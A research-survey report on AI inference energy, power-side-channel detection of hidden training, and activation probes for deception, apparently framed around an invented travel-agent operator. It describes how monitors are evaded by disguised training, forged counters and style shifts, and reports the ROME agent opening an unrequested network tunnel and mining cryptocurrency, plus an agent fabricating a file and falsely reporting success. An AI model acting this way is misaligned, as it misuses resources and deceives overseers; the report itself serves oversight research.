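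In an invented example, the travel agent's servers draw 6.2 kilowatts and generate 3,100 tokens a second for all customers, so each token uses 2 joules. A 500-token answer uses 1,000 joules, or 0.28 Wh, and a 4,000-token answer uses 2.2 Wh. Multiplying by a facility overhead of 1.1 raises these figures to 0.31 and 2.4 Wh.

If the servers in this example are already fully occupied, longer answers leave the power draw at 6.2 kilowatts but reduce the completion rate from 6.2 requests a second to about 0.8. An operator who watches only the power meter would miss the eightfold rise in energy used per request.

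### What changes the energy per token

A server uses much less energy per token when it handles many requests at once, because each weight a chip fetches from memory serves all of them. On a server with eight H100 chips, Yang and Armour found that handling one request at a time used 6.6 times as much GPU energy per token on average as handling many together, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5 across models and tests. The server generated tokens 11 times more slowly but its power fell by only a third, so power is a poor measure of how much work a server is doing.

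Larger models generally use more energy per token. Wang and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on one A100 GPU, using 64-token prompts and 256-token answers. They fitted the line $E = 28.2 + 57.7P$, where $E$ is the energy in joules and $P$ is the number of weights in billions. By this formula, a model with 7 billion weights uses 432 joules and one with 14 billion uses 836.

Niu and colleagues found that energy use rose much less steeply with model size on machines with four H100s, where a Llama model with 70 billion weights used 7.3 times as much energy per token as one with 1 billion. Energy use therefore rose far less than in proportion to size, although they call the trend "super-linear". The rise may be less steep because a very small model cannot keep four large chips busy. Size is also a misleading guide to the energy use of mixture-of-experts models, which use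 only part of their weights for each token. In Niu and colleagues' tests, Mixtral 8×7B used about as much energy per token as an ordinary model with 8 billion weights.

In Yang and Armour's tests, storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut GPU energy by about a quarter and barely changed scores. A quantized copy like this is hard to recognise from the text it produces. An operator who meters their own servers might notice a drop in energy per token if somebody swapped one in, but a customer of an outside service can't measure that energy.

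### The cost of reasoning

Many recent models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Yang and Armour measured how much energy this uses in 86 publicly downloadable models released between July 2024 and August 2026. They kept the servers fully loaded and read the GPUs' own sensors, so their figures exclude energy used by the rest of the server and the building.

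In 44 comparisons that used the same weights on the same hardware, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. The median gain in average test score was 4.5 points, but the score fell in eight comparisons. Some of these losses probably came from the limit on answer length, because the share of answers cut off at the limit rose from 3 to 17 percent.

Energy use per token rises as an answer gets longer. In four models that Yang and Armour allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens, a token near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one near the beginning. The stored results for each request grow with every token, so fewer requests fit in memory together and each accounts for a larger share of the energy used. The straight-line relationship that Wang and colleagues found will therefore underestimate the energy used by very long answers on a busy server.

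Token counts are an even weaker guide to energy use when comparing different models. Ranking models by tokens generated put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order for energy use, and one model used 23 times as much energy as another with a nearly identical token count.

Energy per correct answer also takes quality into account, because it divides all the energy used on a test, including for wrong answers, by the number of right ones. Yang and Armour calculated it for AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Among 29 set-ups that scored at least 80 percent, a correct answer took from 1.5 to 50 Wh of GPU energy, a range of about 33-fold. The lowest figure was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single workstation GPU, and the highest was for GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned on, running on eight H100s. The range reflects differences in both models and hardware. Moving the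 same models among four smaller machines changed their energy use about fourfold at most, so the models probably account for most of the range, although that comparison did not include the eight-H100 server.

### Figures for services that outsiders cannot meter

Customers of a closed service can count the tokens they receive, but they have to estimate the energy per token. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), who work at Microsoft, estimated this by dividing a server's power by the number of tokens it generates each second. They multiplied the result by the length of the answer and the facility overhead, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. For models with more than 200 billion weights, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results ranged from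 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Older estimates that assumed one request at a time were 4 to 20 times too high. The median for long reasoning queries was 3.91 Wh, which Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge is probably too low because they assumed that tokens late in an answer are generated as quickly as earlier ones.

They compared their result with a figure that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in 2025 for the average ChatGPT query. He did not specify the query length, the hardware or the mix of models, and it is unclear whether the figure is a measurement or an estimate.

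| Source | Unit | Boundary | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Answer of 256 tokens | One chip, above idle | 0.12 Wh |
| Google | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Data centre, including idle machines | 0.24 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Ordinary query, estimated | Server and facility overhead | 0.31 Wh |
| Altman | Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | Not stated | 0.34 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Long reasoning query, estimated | Server and facility overhead | 3.91 Wh |
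| Yang and Armour | Correct AIME answer, models above 80 percent | GPUs only | 1.5–50 Wh |

Multiplying the AIME figures by Google's ratio of 1.7 gives them roughly the same measurement boundary as its prompt figure, and raises them to 2.6 to 85 Wh, or about 11 to 350 times the median Gemini prompt. Most of that gap comes from the difference in tasks, since few people ask a chat assistant for competition mathematics. Google's median also does not show how much energy use varies between prompts.

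Other estimates for closed services have weaker evidence behind them. *Breaking the ICE* (Sikand, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) predicts energy from a model's size and the lengths of the prompt and answer, with an average error of 15.3 percent on 46 measurements. It assumes the model handles one request at a time, which commercial services avoid, and its sample results are for models of about 1 to 21 billion weights. The energies it reports also look wrong. One is 3.99 joules for an answer that took 3.75 seconds, an average of about 1 watt, which is implausibly low for a data-centre GPU. The percentage error could still be right if the measured and predicted values contain the same unit error.

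### What developers have to disclose

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record a model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in their technical documentation. A developer who does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Annex XI lists the figure among the details of how the developer built the model, and does not require energy per prompt or set a measurement boundary. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

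Developers have to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Annex XII separately lists what they must tell companies that build products on their models, and it doesn't include energy use. These provisions therefore don't entitle the travel agent's operator to the figure needed to convert a token count into energy use.

### One rise with several possible causes

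In the invented example, energy per request on the operator's own servers climbs from 0.28 to 2.2 Wh. Of the three factors multiplied to give that figure, facility overhead can't be the main cause, because even a rise from 1.05 to 1.40, nearly the whole range that Oviedo and colleagues assume for data centres, would add only a third. The operator should next check whether the number of tokens per request has risen or each token now takes more energy.

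| Possible cause | Harmless or harmful | What changes | Further reading that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers plan harder trips | Harmless | Tokens | The requests themselves |
| A developer switched on reasoning | Harmless | Tokens | Record of configuration changes |
| The agent keeps repeating a failed step | Harmful | Tokens | Log of the agent's actions |
| An intruder has given the agent other work | Harmful | Tokens | Actions compared with customers' requests |
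| Traffic is light, so few requests share the chips | Harmless | Energy per token | Number of requests in progress |
| Customers attach long documents | Harmless | Energy per token | Prompt lengths |
| Somebody installed a larger model | Harmful if unauthorised | Energy per token | Hash of the weights in use |
| Another program, such as a cryptocurrency miner, uses the chips | Harmful | Energy per token | List of running programs; power while the agent is idle |

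Several causes can change energy use at the same time. In Yang and Armour's tests, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, so it would usually explain only part of an eightfold rise. Light traffic could cause a rise that large on its own.

Changes meant to save energy can also lengthen answers. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) automatically shortened prompts, and at the strongest setting the average answer from one DeepSeek model grew from 21 tokens to 798. Johnson, who works for a company in this field, estimated energy from token counts using a formula that was off by about 40 percent on average in an early check, so the token counts are better evidence than the energy figures.

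An operator can't tell from token counts or energy readings whether the agent was planning a difficult itinerary or following an intruder's instructions, so the operator has to examine what the agent did. A serious failure may not raise energy use at all. If the agent deletes a customer database with a 50-token command, generating the command uses 100 joules (about 0.03 Wh), a tenth of the energy of an ordinary request.

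## Can power draw and resource use show what a system is doing?

Changes in a chip's power draw over time show more about what it is doing than its total energy use does, because different kinds of computing load the chip differently. Researchers can often tell from these changes whether a chip is training a model, running a trained one or doing something unrelated to AI.

Most of them are meant for outside inspectors. If a law or treaty limited the training of large models, an inspector would need to know whether a data centre was training one without relying on the owner's word. The travel agent's operator has a smaller version of this problem. Its servers should only run a finished model, so training or cryptocurrency mining on them would mean somebody was misusing them.

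### Why training and inference look different

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the optimiser update is the most distinctive feature of training. The update does little arithmetic on each weight but must fetch and rewrite many of them, so the chip probably spends much of this phase waiting for memory, and its current dips. On a single chip, training therefore appears as stretches of heavy load separated by short, regular dips.

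When many chips train one model, they have to exchange gradients at every step. They all compute at high power and then communicate at lower power, so the whole data centre's power draw rises and falls with them. In published measurements, this cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. A service that answers customers has no such shared cycle, because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

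Training and inference also differ in how much computation they need. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. They conclude that training uses three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. That ratio makes sense for reading text, but the tests by Wang and colleagues showed that generating text takes far more energy per token. An inspector with only a power meter couldn't apply the ratio anyway, because they wouldn't know how many tokens the chip had processed.

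A single average also cannot replace the pattern over time. Rahman and Tajdari took 286 configurations that involved no training and calculated how much arithmetic the chip did per byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of them (35 percent), the result fell within the range for training.

### From a raw trace to a label

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cable that supplies a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 930 traces of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each recorded ten times while it processed text and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and leaving the chip idle.

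The probe took nearly ten million samples a second, so each five-second trace contains about 50 million numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced these to 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the variation in the current is divided between low and high frequencies, for example the share below 2,000 cycles a second. The other eight describe the outline of the trace, such as how often it repeats and how much of it is quiet. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current, so the classifier can't identify training simply from a heavy load.

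The classifier uses random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees that each apply a series of tests to the features. One forest predicts whether the trace comes from AI work. If it does, another predicts whether that work is training or inference.

To test the classifier on models it had not seen, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each group. It labelled 97 percent of traces correctly. Always answering "training" would score 55 percent, because 510 of the 930 traces are of training. Macro F1 corrects for this imbalance. For one class,

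$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the three classes. The classifier scored 0.955, while always answering "training" would score about 0.24.

The high sampling rate mattered little. Almost all of the useful variation was below 20,000 cycles a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp still got about 95 percent accuracy after cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

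A more serious limitation is that their inference traces only cover models processing prompts. None of the models generated text, which loads a chip very differently, so the 97 percent result is weak evidence that the classifier would recognise a chatbot or the travel agent at work. All the traces also came from one chip, and every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update, which a five-second recording of a much larger model might not contain.

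### Slower readings and whole buildings

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already supply, so they needed no probe. They sampled these readings, which included power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 training runs that they had disguised. Using 30-second windows, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

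The classifier had a recall of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.1 percent. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so a chip that never trains anything would set off about 89 false alarms a day. An operator would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which helps only if the errors don't come in long runs.

When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models, it scored over 99 percent on a ninth that was not in the training data. When they trained it on only one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 percent.

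However, these readings come from software on the server. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that someone with full control of a machine can reset, suppress or forge a chip's counters. An intruder on the travel agent's servers might be able to do this as easily as a dishonest data-centre owner. Monfared and colleagues suggest giving the chip calculations to finish within a set time, since a late answer may indicate that the chip is busy with other work. An inspector's own probe also avoids the forgery problem, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering.

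A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies this option using only simulated power traces. In the simulated data centre, one large job takes 90 percent of the computing power and eight small ones share the rest. The detector has to tell whether the large job is training or inference.

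It looks for the rhythm of about one cycle a second. This rhythm drifts in real training when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the detector follows it from one moment to the next. It cuts a five-minute trace into $N = 36$ overlapping frames, divides the range of possible rhythms into narrow frequency bins, and calculates

$$V = \frac{1}{N} \max_{k_1, \ldots, k_N} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \right].$$

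Here $k_j$ is the bin chosen for frame $j$, and $L_{k_j j}$ is the logarithm of the power in that bin relative to the median bin in the same frame. The second sum subtracts one point for each bin the path moves between frames. A real rhythm scores high even if it drifts slowly. Random fluctuations score low because the path has to make many jumps between bins to follow them.

The detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent under moderate drift.

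The meter's averaging window turned out to be critical. Averaging over $\tau$ seconds multiplies a swing of $f$ cycles a second by

$$\left| \frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau} \right|.$$

When power draw rises and falls once a second, half-second averages keep 64 percent of the swing, but one-second averages remove it completely because each reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. Detection in the simulation fell to 32 percent with one-second averages, so an ordinary power display that updates once a second could easily miss the rhythm.

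The task may be harder in real data centres. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against measured traces.

### Training that someone has disguised

An operator who wants to hide training can alter how it runs. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of doing this, each time using a classifier trained on the other three but not on the one being tested. The classifiers detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the methods, and between 48 and 88 percent under the other.

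They raised this to at least 98 percent with an extra rule that searches the trace for a single deep dip. The rule calculates

$$\text{dip depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average}}{\text{median level}}.$$

Under the hardest disguise, the current typically fell to 32 percent of its median level, a depth of 0.68. The threshold in this test was 0.32. Gargiulo and Kulp set it so that the rule would add no false alarms on their own recordings, so that result does not show how often the rule would raise them elsewhere. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures.

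Rahman and Tajdari designed their hardest disguises for training after studying an earlier version of their classifier. The classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of training under these disguises before it had examples of them, and all of it afterward. They also found that a meter at the wall socket could help on a desktop computer. Ordinary work used 68 to 80 watts outside the GPU, while some disguises raised this to between 180 and 230 watts, which the GPU's own readings didn't include.

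In the data-centre simulation, the most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute traces. Over a full day, a test that combined all the traces still flagged 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent per run. When Kimpson and colleagues used this disguise while training a small language model on a real chip, the model needed about 93 percent more training text to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

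### Checking for undeclared work

Classifiers have the most trouble with disguises missing from their training data, and an inspector can't collect examples of every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses a method that doesn't need such examples. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the chip's current while it does that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different from the recording.

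Kimpson tested this on one H200 GPU with a small model of 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. Kimpson then hid training periods of 5 seconds to 4 minutes among periods of text generation. The monitor detected all 188 training periods that the test could score, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, though a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour while the chip is active.

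The recordings have to be representative. When Kimpson used a few minutes of text generation from a single day as the reference, 29 percent of text generation from other days looked abnormal. Incomplete recordings caused a more worrying failure. The monitor learns what is normal from one set of recordings and sets its alarm threshold from another. Kimpson left prompt reading and the idle chip out of the first set but kept the idle chip in the second. The idle chip then looked so unusual that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 periods of training. It also raised no false alarms, so the inspector would have had no sign that it was failing.

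An inspector can test for this failure by running training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the broken one flagged 0.17 percent. This check is incomplete, because a monitor that recognises ordinary training may still miss training mixed with permitted work.

Kimpson also applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. Both had scored highly on the original data, but each failed in a different way on the new recordings. The one that had learned from disguised examples labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4 percent of windows, but it missed all of one run in which training and inference shared the chip.

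| Study | Data | Main result | Training under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured, one GPU | 97% accuracy across three classes | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the dip rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Measured, nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, training or not | 43–87% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | 27% detected in five minutes; 87% of runs in a day |
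| Kimpson | Measured, one GPU | All 188 hidden periods detected | At least 99.9% detected |

The last column can't rank the methods, because each study used different disguises. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the monitor and left out the type on which the earlier classifiers had done worst.

### How a firewall exposed the ROME agent

ROME is an AI agent that writes code and carries out other tasks on a computer. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report by the team that built it, describes an incident during ROME's training by reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which checks network traffic against security rules, reported a burst of violations from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach the company's internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

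The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. It then compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and records of the agent's actions during training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

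In the most striking case, the agent opened a network tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming connections. It also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The tasks neither requested nor required either action. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of training a tool-using agent with reinforcement learning. They do not report how many episodes there were or how much computing went into mining.

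The first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves, and the team doesn't credit power readings with finding the miner. Telemetry helped the team trace the traffic to the agent, but only after the firewall had provided specific times to check. A power classifier might have detected the mining if the mining had run alone on a chip for long enough, although nobody tested this on ROME. The classifier would probably have missed the tunnel, which needs hardly any computing.

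### Activity and purpose

The data-centre detector responds to a regular rhythm, which can have sources other than training, so even a correct detection of that rhythm may not mean that a model is being trained. Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second that came from a chip's own power control, and they expect that large batches of inference could also produce a training-like cycle. Labels in small experiments can also imply too much. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, used the same matrix-multiplication routine for their "training" and "miner" workloads, so separating the two is weak evidence about real mining.

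Kimpson's monitor can show only that work is undeclared, not what the work is. When the chip ran programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. It also flagged every window of real training and every window of a run in which the model learned nothing because each update was discarded.

The goal of a training run is even harder to detect. Suppose one person trains the travel agent's model to refuse fraudulent refunds, and another trains a copy to approve any refund request that contains a secret phrase. If both runs use the same hardware, settings and amount of text, they perform the same operations in the same order. They differ in the words of the examples and the answers that training rewards. Gargiulo and Kulp's features describe the rhythm and frequencies of the current, which could be nearly identical in both runs. None of the four studies compared training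 towards different goals, so this conclusion is based on how training works rather than a direct test.

Physical signals can sometimes carry more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed a user's text from the way a mixture-of-experts model handled it. An inspector who could recover training examples this way would learn much more about a run's purpose, but power monitoring would then lose the privacy that makes it attractive to data-centre owners. An operator who finds unexpected training on their own servers can read the examples directly from the files.

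## Can signals inside the model warn of trouble?

A model that approves fraudulent refunds may draw the same power as one that refuses them, but their activations must differ somewhere, because the two models give different answers. Researchers have looked for activation patterns that accompany lying, hidden goals and other warning signs. Many use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The travel agent's operator can run a probe only on a model whose activations they can record. A customer who receives only text from an outside service has to rely on the provider to run one.

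### How to build a probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build a probe for deception. A researcher starts by feeding the model about 200 short factual statements, each one twice, as though the model had written it. The instructions before the statement tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive person in the other, and each copy is labelled accordingly.

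As the model processes each copy, a program records the model's activations at one layer, which is one stage of the calculation. The program leaves out the last five tokens, so the recorded part of a statement about the blue whale may end before the word "largest" or "smallest". This keeps the probe from simply learning which statements are true. The program then averages the activations over the remaining tokens to get one list of numbers, $h$, for each copy.

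A standard method called logistic regression then fits the formula

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one coefficient for each activation, $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its coefficient and adds up the results, and $b$ is a constant. The formula gives 0.5 when $w \cdot h + b$ is 0 and 0.88 when it is 2. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the formula gives high values for the deceptive copies and low values for the honest ones. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

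That 0.88 estimates the probability that a statement followed the deceptive instructions, in data where half of the statements did, which is different from the probability that the model is lying. Even if real lies looked exactly like the training examples, an operator would have to correct the figure for how rare lies are. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a reading of 0.88 means there is about a 0.07 percent chance that a given answer is.

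To turn the score into an alarm, the researcher runs the probe on harmless examples and picks a threshold that only, say, 1 percent of them exceed. Finally, the researcher measures recall on new data, which should come from different situations because a probe can do well on statements like those it was trained on by picking up a quirk of the instructions.

Every token has its own activations, so monitoring a long answer requires choosing how to combine them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares several methods, including taking the average and taking the maximum. An average can dilute the signal from one false sentence in a long report, while a maximum makes a false alarm more likely with each additional harmless token.

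### High AUROC and low recall

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes of this kind on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes had been trained only on simple facts, yet their AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026).

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) later tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put them under pressure, for instance by making a tool fail. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem, while another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label.

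An AI judge compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled the reports that misled the user. On runs by Google's Gemini models, a probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold.

| False-positive rate per turn | Recall on 37 runs with false claims |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 runs) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 runs) |
| 5% | 100% (37 runs) |

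Most of the deceptive runs scored between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the harmless turns. That is enough for an excellent AUROC, but it is a serious weakness when harm is rare and false alarms must be few.

Even these figures somewhat overstate performance, because Zhang and colleagues counted recall per run but false positives per turn. If turns were independent, a false-positive rate of 1 percent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15 percent of harmless runs of 16 turns, the benchmark's average length.

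Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to GLM's activations rather than Gemini's. The same method would work for other closed models, but the probe can only respond to what GLM picks up from the text. It cannot detect anything that Gemini computed but did not write down.

### Probes against text monitors

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results by training on far more data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a falsehood. They define a falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false. A model's beliefs are hard to establish, so they mostly chose cases where the truth appears in the conversation itself, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned.

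They then tested the probes on agents given a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each action, a program sent the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. The program filled in the reply itself, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies indicated whether "No" would be a lie.

The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of simulated tasks. The best AI monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On Qwen3.5-397B, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. The best probe for each agent also beat a self-report based on how likely the agent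 was to admit the side task.

The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they had no access to the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The agent's activations, however, could reflect the side-task instructions it had received. The result therefore does not show that probes outperform a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the harmless steps of the test itself. This allows a fair comparison between detectors but does not show that the false-positive rate would stay at 1 percent on an operator's own traffic. In BashArena, the long runs caused false alarms until the question referred specifically to a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect can't write such a specific question.

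The two projects measured different things, so their recall figures do not contradict each other.

| | AgentDecept | FIBS probes on agents |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a positive case | A report that misleads the user, whatever the agent believed | A step taken after the agent has begun a hidden side task |
| Why the agent misbehaves | It is under pressure but still has an honest option | Its instructions include the side task |
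| Source of the activations | Another model reading the transcript | The agent's own model |
| Unit for recall | Whole run | Single step |
| Unit for false positives | Single turn | Single step |

AgentDecept is closer to the travel agent's situation because nobody told its agents to lie. But 37 runs is a small sample, so each one changes recall by 2.7 percentage points.

### When the style or the kind of lie changes

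Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that changing the style of a model's answers can defeat a probe. Kumar trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, using questions that came with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. On the largest model, with 27 billion weights, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485, no better than guessing, across eight styles that included pirate talk, sarcasm and formal academic prose.

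When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four rose from an average of 0.485 to 0.983. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the failure. However, the new probe also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles, so the change of layer seems to account for most of the improvement.

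The experiment also raises doubts about what the probes detect. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these cases as highly as the successful lies, so they had apparently learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. This could be useful if an intruder tells the travel agent to deceive customers, but less so if the agent starts to mislead them without being told to.

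Probes can also fail on kinds of lies missing from their training data. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard honest-or-deceptive recipe on ten sets of examples, using a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. The AUROC averaged 0.689 across the ten sets. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model was instructed to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on questions where pressure in the prompt led the model to contradict facts it knew. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported their best result on a model with 70 billion weights, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

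The instructions used in training explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of layer. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these probes for each set of examples gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe across all sets. The higher figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing its score.

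They conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it fears and build a probe for that kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to cover many kinds at once by using 28 groups of training examples. Their success on agents may show that broad training works, but model size could also explain part of it. Every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family they tested. Nobody has yet settled the disagreement by testing both approaches on the same large model and the same unfamiliar lies.

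### A score below chance

Reinforcement learning can also disrupt a probe. Jayabahu cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 outside the probe's training domain, although the reinforcement learning had never used the probe's score. The effect varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank cases in the wrong order. Jayabahu argues that the probe's training data can cause this, so the score alone doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth.

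The argument uses a simple game in which a model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true number and a rival the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret number but uses only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the secret number is always the same as the answer the model should give. The probe may have learned to read either one, and the researcher can't tell which from the training data.

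With a rival, the two are opposites. If the probe has learned the required answer, it ranks the secret numbers backwards, even though the model's activations still contain the secret. For any probe trained only on allies, the two scores on rivals are tied together by arithmetic:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{secret}}.$$

Jayabahu tested this on a Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive rivals every time. At the model's final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret number, equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000.

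The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it had labelled examples of deception, which an operator rarely has. The secret number was also in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu did not repeat the experiments in which other researchers' probes had failed, so the argument doesn't explain those failures. It does show that a low score doesn't prove a model has hidden or lost the truth.

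Retraining a probe can also make its performance unstable. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different instructions without changing its weights. Probes retrained for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. If the travel agent's operator retrained the probe after every change to the agent's instructions, a sudden drop in AUROC might come from the new probe rather than the agent. Running the old probe alongside the new one would help the operator tell which had caused the drop.

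Real examples of a model's deception are scarce, so operators may have to train probes with only a few. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this with one to ten positive examples and found that adding all the available harmless examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of both. This raised recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate by 3.4 percentage points on a test of honesty and by 9.3 points on spam detection, a much easier task. Extra positive examples written by another AI model also helped in small numbers, but ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the other model's style.

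### Can a probe find a hidden goal?

Some lies don't contradict anything else in the conversation. For example, a model's denial that it has a hidden goal reads the same whether it is true or false. Cooney and colleagues (2026) trained models to pursue hidden goals and deny them, and found that probes could not reliably detect the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these models and on an eighth they trained themselves.

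The probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The test data included only lies that a monitor reading the chain of thought had also flagged, and honest denials that it had not, so the cases were probably clearer than those an operator would see. The models' own tendency to admit the lie was about as good a signal, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

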